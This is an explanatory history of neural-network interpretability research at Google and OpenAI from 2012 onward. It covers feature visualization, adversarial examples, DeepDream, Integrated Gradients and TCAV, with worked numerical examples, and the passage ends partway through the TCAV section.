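# How Google and OpenAI learned to study the inside of neural networks, 2012 to 2026

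## What there is to explain inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers used in those steps little by little until the outputs are good enough. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out what information a trained network holds at each stage and how it arrives at its output. Researchers at Google and OpenAI developed many of the field's methods between 2012 and 2026, first on networks that classify photographs and later on the language models behind chatbots.

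The field exists because nobody writes the finished program. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI said that it designs the rules for training its models, but their behaviour emerges from billions of adjusted connections that no person can easily decipher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the process in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the water, light and trellis but not the exact shape. A researcher who has the network can read and change every number in it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the numbers have no labels to show what they do.

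### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neuron in such a network is a small formula that outputs a single number. Take a picture with only two pixels, left and right, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a network with two neurons, A and B:

A = max(0, left − right − 0.1)

B = max(0, right − left − 0.1)

output = 2 × A + 3 × B

The multipliers (1 and −1 for the pixels, 2 and 3 for the neurons) are the weights. The constant −0.1 is a bias, which here keeps a neuron's output at zero unless the two pixels differ by more than 0.1. The max(0, …) step, which replaces negative results with zero, is called ReLU. Without a step like this, stacking layers would be pointless, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

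If the left pixel is 0.9 and the right pixel is 0.3, A outputs 0.5, B outputs 0, and the network's output is 1.0. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A and B form a layer, and the layer's activations form a vector, (0.5, 0).

A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. If the left pixel rises from 0.9 to 1.0, A rises to 0.6 and the output to 1.2, so the gradient of the output with respect to the left pixel is 2. For the right pixel it is −2. Weights have gradients too, and training relies on them. Suppose the correct output for this picture were 1.5. The training procedure, called gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would shrink or enlarge the error, moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and goes on to the next example. On this picture only A's weights would move,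 because B is inactive and a tiny change in its weights would not affect the output.

Gradients are also useful after training. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), for example, estimates a neuron's effect on an output by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for A and 0 × 3 = 0 for B, so A accounts for the whole result.

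This network is small enough to understand by reading its weights. A responds when the left pixel is clearly brighter, B responds when the right pixel is, and the output is large when there is an edge between them. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and no one knows beforehand which concepts, such as "edge", describe what they compute.

### An image network: InceptionV1

Much of the early work at both companies used one image classifier, GoogLeNet, which later papers mostly call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It is a 22-layer version of a Google network design codenamed Inception, and it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs.

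InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on every patch of the picture. Applying neuron A to every pair of neighbouring pixels in a photograph produces a map of where brightness drops from left to right. This map is called a channel. InceptionV1 evaluates each neuron hundreds of times per photograph, once for each overlapping patch. At each position, the activations of all the channels in a layer form a vector, which can have 512 entries.

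The layer names recur throughout the literature. The first three layers are plain convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2), followed by nine layers from mixed3a to mixed5b. Each "mixed" layer joins the results of several parallel branches that cover patches of different sizes. The digit gives the stage and the letter gives the position within it, so mixed4e is the fifth and last layer of stage four. Between stages, the network keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so later stages work on a coarser grid and each of their neurons covers more of the picture. After mixed5b, the network computes one score, called a logit, for each class, such as "fireboat" or "streetcar", and then converts these scores into probabilities.

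According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, early layers such as mixed3b represent textures and simple patterns, middle layers such as mixed4c represent things that many classes share (eyes, leaves, water), and the later layer mixed5b represents things close to the classes themselves. Google trained the network only to name the class of an image. *Curve Detectors*, a later article from OpenAI, notes how odd it is that neurons that detect curves appeared even though the training gave no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons.

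### A language network: the transformer

Modern language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every position in the text then carries its own running vector through all the layers. The collective name for these vectors is the residual stream. No layer overwrites the stream. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back:

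new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, converts the matches into proportions that sum to 1, and adds a blend of the corresponding values, in those proportions, to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form, where *h* is the vector at one position:

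MLP(*h*) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁*h* + b₁) + b₂

This has the same form as the two-pixel network, with *h* in place of the pixels. W₁ holds the weights into the neurons, b₁ their biases, and W₂ the weights out of them. The layer of neurons is typically much wider than the stream, and each neuron adds a whole vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, instead of the single number that A and B each added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a logit for every possible next token.

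Each head and MLP only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the original token vector plus all their contributions. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one of them contributed. The sum is exact except for a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues leave out of their formulas because, for a fixed input, it mostly reweights the contributions.

### Neurons, directions and features

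In the two-pixel network the property "there is an edge here, whichever side is brighter" belongs to neither neuron. The output finds it by combining A and B with weights 2 and 3. A weighted combination of this kind is a direction in the space of the layer's activations, here the direction (2, 3), and a single neuron is just the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether by one neuron or by a direction. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues give the name "feature" to the structure in activation space itself, and they require that it both predict the property and causally affect what the model does about it.)

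Researchers in this field have long disagreed about whether to study neurons or directions. Neurons can be expected to matter inside an MLP because ReLU acts on each one separately, which gives the neurons' own axes a special status. In the residual stream, no operation singles out any axis, and a feature may lie along any direction. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One hypothesis, superposition, is that this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues conclude that the view of concepts as directions also has limits, holding in some settings and failing in others.

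Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. The evidence on single neurons is mixed. In some networks, how selectively a neuron responds poorly predicts how much the network's performance depends on it. In others, researchers found readable neurons and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

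### Three questions

The methods answer three different questions about a network.

One question is which part of the input mattered. Methods that answer it are called attribution methods. The answer depends on the method, even for the two-pixel network. The gradients give the pixels scores of 2 and −2, which are equal in size. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness gives 1.8 and −0.6. Both sets of scores are defensible, but they differ on how much the right pixel counted.

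Researchers can also try to explain what a part of the network represents. They can collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, generate such an input by optimization (feature visualization), or train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether a layer's activations carry some piece of information. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described the young field as having two main threads, feature visualization and attribution.

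The remaining question is how the weights compute the result. In the example, the weights 1 and −1 show that A subtracts one pixel from the other. A list of the pictures that activate A most strongly would not establish this. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI took up this question for InceptionV1. They aimed to find algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons, in pieces of the network they called circuits.

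Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A map of influential pixels can correctly show which region of a photograph influenced the network's output without showing what the network detected there.

### When a readable example counts as evidence

A hypothesis about a neuron can fit every case a researcher has seen and still be wrong, so the researcher has to test it by predicting a new case. Suppose a researcher has seen neuron A on only three pictures, with brightnesses (0.9, 0.3), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), and it responded to all of them. The hypothesis "A detects a bright left pixel" fits all three. If that were right, A would also respond to the picture (0.9, 0.9), but it outputs 0. The same thing happens with real networks. An automatic labelling method matched one early channel of InceptionV1 to cats, but when researchers at OpenAI studied the channel more closely,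 it seemed to detect whiskers that point left.

The second basic check is to intervene, because correct predictions about A don't show that the network uses it. If training had left the weight from A to the output at 0, A would respond to the same pictures and every prediction about it would come true, but it would have no effect on the result. In the network as trained, setting A to 0 on the picture (0.9, 0.3) lowers the output from 1.0 to 0, which shows that the network uses A on that input. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between information that someone can decode from a network and information that the network's later steps use. They note that language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

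Barez and colleagues combine the two checks in a hypothetical example. A neuron is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and turning it up or down shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Given both results, they are willing to say that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue.

Interventions can also mislead. When neuroscientists silence a particular brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down at once, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so the experiment overstates what the region itself does. In transformers, removing an attention head understates its importance, because later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what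 operation the component performs and derive from that which quantities should change, where, and which should stay the same. This is a much stricter test than showing that removing a part has some effect, and a good deal of published work does not meet it.

### The laboratories and the people

Four groups at the two companies did much of the work. Google Brain was Google's research team for deep learning, the study of networks with many layers. People + AI Research, or PAIR, is a Google group that studies how people understand and use machine learning. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, merged with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The Clarity team did the early work at OpenAI.

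People and methods often moved between the companies. Olah came to Google Brain as an intern in 2015 and worked there on DeepDream, which made pictures by exaggerating whatever a network detected in them. In 2018 he left to lead interpretability at OpenAI, but researchers from both companies produced the activation atlases of 2019 together. He left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with Amodei and others. Several of his co-authors joined him there, and they turned from image networks to language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, describes how Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions) prompted a flurry of further work, in which both OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. Neel Nanda, a co-author of Anthropic's first transformer papers,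 went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind. OpenAI again had a mechanistic interpretability team by November 2025, led by Dan Mossing, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025).

### The term "mechanistic interpretability"

Olah coined the name of that team's field, "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first public use to the series of OpenAI articles that began with *Zoom In* in March 2020. At the time, "machine learning" mostly meant work on images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the pixels that influenced an output. Several studies had cast doubt on those maps, and Olah wanted a term to distinguish circuit analysis from them. In 2021, his group at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition, which compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled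 program.

The dispute began when the term spread to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been probing these models and analysing their neurons and attention patterns since about 2016. Newcomers, many of them motivated by concern about the dangers of AI, published on blogs and forums and often did not know this literature. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), NLP researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations went deeper.

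Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use: research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that inspects a network's internals, whatever one particular community of researchers produces, and interpretability as a whole. They show that the label is applied inconsistently. An influential guide to the field counted activation patching (copying an activation from one run of a network into another) as mechanistic, but did not count a well-known paper that used activation patching to edit a model's knowledge. Mechanistic researchers have since taken up gradient-based attribution, which Olah meant the term to exclude. Some researchers would restrict the term to work that traces a complete causal path from input to output, which would rule out most of the early work called mechanistic.

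Researchers even disagree about who uses the word "mechanistic". *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academia has not broadly adopted it, while Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers taking it up, partly because students and funders like it. The second account has better support, and Barez and colleagues also describe separate communities converging under the term. Their survey says mechanistic work must examine a model's internals and make causal claims based on interventions. An ordinary probe doesn't meet the second condition until someone uses what it found to change the model's behaviour. The survey still counts the visualization work of the 2010s as part of the field's history, although much of that work involved no intervention.

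## From the cat neuron to DeepDream, 2012 to 2015

### A neuron for cats

In 2012 a team from Google and Stanford presented a network with neurons that responded to human faces and to cats, although nobody had labelled any of its training pictures. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether unlabelled images alone could produce such selective neurons. The idea came from neuroscience, where some recordings suggest that the brain has cells that respond to one category of thing, or even to one person, informally known as "grandmother neurons".

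The training set consisted of one 200 × 200 pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The team ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random patches from these frames and found faces in fewer than 3% of them.

The network was an autoencoder, which learns by reproducing its own input. It had three stages, and for each one training minimised this sum over the images:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

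Here x is the input to the stage, W₁ holds the weights into the neurons, and W₂ holds the weights that rebuild x from them. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, each Hⱼ pools a small group of neurons, and the penalty keeps the activity of most groups low on any given image. λ, which the team set to 0.1, balances the two terms, and ε is a small constant. The sparse autoencoders of the 2020s have a similar two-part objective, but researchers train them on another network's activations instead of on pictures. Google's network had about a billion adjustable weights, when other large networks had around 10 million. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

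The team then searched for a neuron that detected faces. They assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified every image that activated it above the threshold as a face, and recorded the best accuracy. The best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy. They repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, and the best neuron reached 74.8%.

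These figures are less impressive than the neuron's later fame suggests. Answering "no cat" every time would have been right for 64.8% of the images, and the cat neuron was wrong on about a quarter of them. The team also chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which tends to raise the score. But in the same search on an untrained copy of the network, the best neuron reached only 66.0% for cats and 67.0% for faces, so training accounts for most of the gain. The best of 100,000 random patches from the training images, used as a simple template, did better than the untrained network, scoring 74.0% on faces and about 67% on cats.

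In the most informative control, the team removed every training image in which the face detector found a face and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, below that of the best template, so the face neuron depended on the network having seen faces. The original face neuron also kept responding when the team shifted, enlarged or rotated a small set of face images, so it was not matching one fixed pattern of pixels. The team then computed the input that would activate each neuron most. For the cat neuron, this was a faint but recognisable cat's face. They did not switch the neuron off to see what else in the network depended on it.

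### Words as directions

The cat neuron encouraged the view that each concept has its own neuron in a network. Research on words soon suggested that networks might represent concepts as directions instead. A language network begins by converting each word into a vector. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the vectors learned by one such network at Microsoft Research. They found that the same relation between two words tends to appear as the same difference between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen".

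Tomas Mikolov moved to Google, where his team developed word2vec, a way to learn word vectors with much less computation. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the non-linear hidden layer and trained the simpler model on billions of words. One of their two designs, skip-gram, uses each word in a text to predict the words around it.

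An analogy works as follows. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with France at (3, 1), Paris at (3, 2), Italy at (1, 3) and Rome at (1, 4). (The numbers are invented.)

Paris − France = (0, 1)

Italy + (0, 1) = (1, 4), which is Rome

The difference (0, 1) acts as a "capital of" direction, although the model was never explicitly taught about capitals. Real word2vec vectors have hundreds of entries, and the sum never exactly matches a word's vector, so the program returns the word whose vector is closest in direction. On a test of about 19,500 such questions, the best Google model got 65.6% right, counting only exact matches. The errors were often near misses. Given Japan and sushi, one model paired France with tapas, and given copper and Cu, it paired uranium with plutonium.

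Part of this success comes from a rule that stops the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot removed the rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), accuracy on Google's test fell from 74% to 21%. The program now usually returned one of the question's own words. Asked what is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", it answered "king", because the difference between "man" and "woman" is often too small to move the sum far from "king". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured the consistency of the differences with new methods and found that several standard sets of word vectors do encode relations consistently, though less cleanly than the famous examples suggest.

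A second Google paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), offered a reason why adding word vectors works. Skip-gram predicts a neighbouring word from the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and the logarithm of the predicted probability grows in step with that dot product. According to the paper, adding two word vectors therefore corresponds to multiplying two sets of probabilities. The words that both vectors make likely rank highest, which is why "Russia" plus "river" lands near "Volga River".

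Word2vec's predictions depend on the dot products between its vectors. Applying the same rotation to every vector in the model changes the individual entries but leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, the same. The training objective thus gives no reason for any one entry to represent royalty or any other concept, which makes the vectors hard to interpret one entry at a time.

### Random directions and adversarial examples

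This argument seemed to apply less to image networks, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether the neurons in these networks were special in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the images that most activated single neurons, which was the usual way to interpret them, and then did the same for random directions in the same layer. In a layer of three neurons, one such direction is (0.5, −0.7, 0.5).

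"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions, which are random weighted combinations of neurons. It used images that the networks had not seen in training, first handwritten digits and then photographs shown to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The top digits for one neuron all had a rounded stroke at the bottom, and the top digits for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons, and the paper concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual neurons.

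This finding undermined the standard evidence for a readable neuron. If a random mixture of neurons also yields a set of similar pictures, such a set doesn't show that a neuron is a natural unit of the network. Le and colleagues had compared their face neuron with templates and untrained neurons, but not with random mixtures of the neurons around it.

However, the experiment does not fully support the conclusion. The researchers judged the rows of images by eye and did not measure their coherence. In a late layer, similar images have similar activations, so the top images along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. The result shows that looking at top images cannot distinguish neurons from random directions, but another test might.

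The paper's second finding began with a search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a wrong label. In symbols, for an image x and a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here r is the change and f is the classifier. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate search guided by gradients, which succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet label a whole set of photographs "ostrich" with changes that a person could hardly see, averaging 0.65% of the brightness range. They named such altered images adversarial examples.

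Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 6% of the brightness range cut a network's accuracy to zero. With random noise more than fifteen times as large, which left the digits barely readable, the network still got half of them right. Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another. The team trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, made adversarial examples for the first, and enlarged the changes to 10% of the brightness range. The second network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size.

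Google's YouTube network had the same weakness. The team trained a car classifier on the network's last layer, then altered photographs of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them, though people could still see the cars.

This meant that a description of a neuron based on ordinary photographs could fail on images that look identical to them. A neuron described as a "car detector" should respond to anything that looks like a car. These pictures looked like cars and were nearly identical to ones the network recognised, but its output did not match the description.

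Researchers disagreed about what caused adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they lie in small pockets, too improbable to turn up in a test set but close to nearly every image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that the networks were too linear. If a neuron adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, then raising the pixels with weight 1 by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 shifts the sum by 100, although no single pixel has visibly changed. This explanation also led to a fast way of generating adversarial examples and suggested why examples made for one network can fool others.

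*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested an assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A ReLU network divides its inputs into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. This counts against the strict version of the explanation, which requires both images to lie in the same region. A network could still be roughly linear across many small regions, though, in which case the explanation would hold approximately.

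### Gradient ascent on an image

Le and colleagues drew their cat's face with a technique from the Université de Montréal. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had noticed a drawback of collecting top images, which is that an image may activate a neuron because of one small part, and it is hard to tell which. They proposed to construct the input instead. Their method, which they called activation maximization, adjusts the image and, unlike training, leaves the weights fixed:

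1. Start with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image to the average size (the length of its pixel vector) of the real examples, and repeat until the activation stops rising.

Take a neuron that computes 2a − b from two pixels a and b. The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. From (0.1, 0.1), where the activation is 0.1, one step of size 0.1 gives

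(0.1 + 0.1 × 2, 0.1 − 0.1 × 1) = (0.3, 0.0)

and the activation rises to 0.6. The next step would lead to (0.5, −0.1), with an activation of 1.1, and the one after that still higher. This neuron has no maximum, so without some limit the pixels would grow for ever. That is why the fourth step rescales the image.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Starting from nine different noise images, they usually got roughly the same pattern for a given neuron, and that pattern mostly did not activate other neurons strongly. The result surprised them, because nothing guaranteed a single best pattern. On patches 20 pixels wide, however, different starting points led to different patterns.

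At Oxford, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a full-sized classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Labels made one part of the work easier. Le and colleagues had needed annotated test images to find out which neuron responded to cats, whereas a classifier has one output for each class. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximised

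S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the score for the class and the second term penalises large pixel values. For the neuron 2a − b with λ = 1, this moves the best image from infinity to (1, −0.5). (Negative values were allowed, because the network measured pixels relative to the average training image.) They maximised the raw score and not the final probability, since a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The resulting pictures contained recognisable parts of objects, often several versions overlapping in one image.

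Gradient ascent from noise is almost the same calculation as the search for an adversarial example. Both change an image's pixels along a gradient while the network's weights stay fixed. The adversarial search starts from a photograph, keeps the change small, and finds pixel patterns that raise a class score without looking like the class. Gradient ascent from noise can produce the same kind of pattern, and then the researcher learns very little from the image.

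### Inceptionism and DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, a blog post of 18 June 2015, the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described starting from noise and adjusting the image towards "banana". They reported that this did not work very well alone, but worked once they added a prior, which required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, from the same month, also added constraints because earlier images had been hard to recognise. Researchers later developed better constraints.

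A prior helps determine what the picture shows, and one strong enough to remove noise can also remove part of what the researcher wanted to see. Suppose the score for the two-pixel neuron 2a − b includes a penalty of 10(a − b)², and both pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Without the penalty, the best image is (1, 0), one bright pixel next to a dark one. With it, the best image is (1, 0.95), which is almost uniform. The penalty has removed most of the contrast the neuron responds to from the picture, although the neuron itself has not changed.

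Google's engineers produced recognisable images for many classes, which showed that a network trained only to tell images apart also holds much of the information needed to generate them. The images for "dumbbell" exposed a fault, because every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This example is the post's best evidence that such pictures can be useful, because a high accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. The engineers did not test their guess. Running the network on photographs of dumbbells on the floor, and of arms without dumbbells, would have shown how much its answer depended on the arm.

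The post then described the technique that became known as DeepDream. The engineers started with a photograph or a painting instead of noise, chose a layer, and amplified whatever it was already detecting instead of raising the score of one class. A simple objective with this effect is the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The gradient of a square is proportional to the activation, so a neuron at 0.5 has five times as much weight in the next change to the image as a neuron at 0.1. If part of a cloud weakly activates neurons that respond to birds, the first step makes that part look slightly more like a bird. Those neurons then respond more strongly, and the next step increases the resemblance. After many steps, the cloud contains a detailed bird.

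The result depended on the choice of layer, the training data and the starting picture. Early layers filled a picture with strokes and ornamental patterns, while later ones produced whole objects, which gave the engineers a rough sense of how abstract each layer was. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so animals appeared in the clouds. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

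Most people came across these images as art. On 1 July 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream*, after many questions from programmers and artists. Users could choose which layer to use, how many times to repeat the process and how far to zoom in between repetitions. Google suggested the tag #deepdream for sharing the results. Websites and phone apps soon offered the effect to people unfamiliar with neural networks.

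DeepDream was a weaker research tool than the class images in the same post. A picture of a banana generated from noise corresponds to one known output, but a DeepDream picture combines the starting photograph with the responses of every neuron in a layer, so a researcher who sees a bird in a cloud cannot tell which neurons put it there.

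## Which inputs and which concepts mattered: Google's attribution methods, 2017 to 2018

Google's 2015 pictures showed what a network responds to in general, but not why it made a particular decision. A doctor who uses a network to assess an eye scan wants to know which parts of that scan led to the output. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues had proposed a simple way to find out, by computing the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and displaying the results as a picture called a saliency map.

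### How a gradient can miss the cause

A gradient measures only what happens when an input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how misleading this can be with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. Both scores attribute none of the output to x, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

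Image classifiers can level off in the same way. Once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "fireboat", making the boat slightly clearer hardly changes the network's output. The pixels that produced the answer then have gradients close to zero, and irrelevant pixels can dominate the map.

### Integrated Gradients

The three researchers, all at Google, proposed to start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and to add up the gradients while gradually turning the baseline into the real input. They called the method Integrated Gradients. For an input x, a baseline x′ and pixel i, the score is

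IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is a black image, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along this path, and the formula multiplies it by the pixel's change in value from baseline to input.

For the function F above, take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5:

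IG = (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1

The input x now gets full credit for the rise in the output from 0 to 1. This works for any number of inputs, because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In the two-pixel network from the start of this history, multiplying gradients by brightness gave scores of 1.8 and −0.6 for the picture (0.9, 0.3). These sum to 1.2, but the network's output was 1.0. On the path from a black image to this picture, neuron A stays at 0 for the first sixth, because the two pixels do not yet differ by more than 0.1. The average gradients are therefore 5/6 of 2 and −2, and multiplying them by brightness gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.0.

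A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true value. They advised developers to check that the scores add up to the change in output, and to use more steps if they do not.

The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the two-pixel picture is white, (1, 1), instead of black, the left pixel scores −0.17 and the right pixel 1.17. These also sum to 1.0, but now the right pixel gets the credit, because the important difference from a white picture is that the right side is dark. The team recommended a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image. With a black baseline, however, a pixel that is black in the photograph always scores zero because it matches the baseline, even if the network relied on its being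 black.

### Arguing from axioms

The team did not trust the available experiments, so they chose the method by listing properties that any attribution should have. If a researcher deletes the top-ranked pixels and the class score does not fall as expected, the attribution method may be wrong, the network may be behaving strangely, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. The team found no experiment that could separate these causes.

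One of their axioms, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate it, as F shows, and so does Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output to the pixels. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring. The methods DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid the flat regions by using large steps instead of gradients, but they violate implementation invariance.

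Two further requirements are linearity and a zero score for any input that the function ignores. The economist Eric Friedman's earlier work on sharing costs implies that only methods that add up gradients along some path meet all the requirements. Of these methods, only the one that uses the straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) developed this argument further.

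The axioms still allow more than one method, because a method may average over several paths. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ determines the minimum all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

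Their applications provide a different kind of evidence. On a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the scores were concentrated on lesions in the retina, positive at the edges and negative inside. A network that sorted questions by type used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, an accident of its training data. In a chemistry network, atoms of the same type in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. The team investigated and found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. This case is the most convincing, because the scores led the team to a fault that they could confirm without relying on the scores.

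Saliency maps also tend to look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes how to make them look more coherent by adding random noise to many copies of the picture, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. Researchers can apply this method to plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

### From pixels to concepts: TCAV

A saliency map for a zebra may highlight the animal's flank, but the network could be responding there to the stripes, the colour or the outline. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user ask about one of these concepts directly. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher does the following:

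1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
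5. For each picture of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra logit rises as the layer's activations move along *v*.
6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it rises.

The rate in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · *v*

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra logit. Suppose the layer has two neurons and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). For a picture where the logit's gradient is (2, −1), S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the logit. For another picture, where the gradient is (0.5, −1), S is −0.5. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

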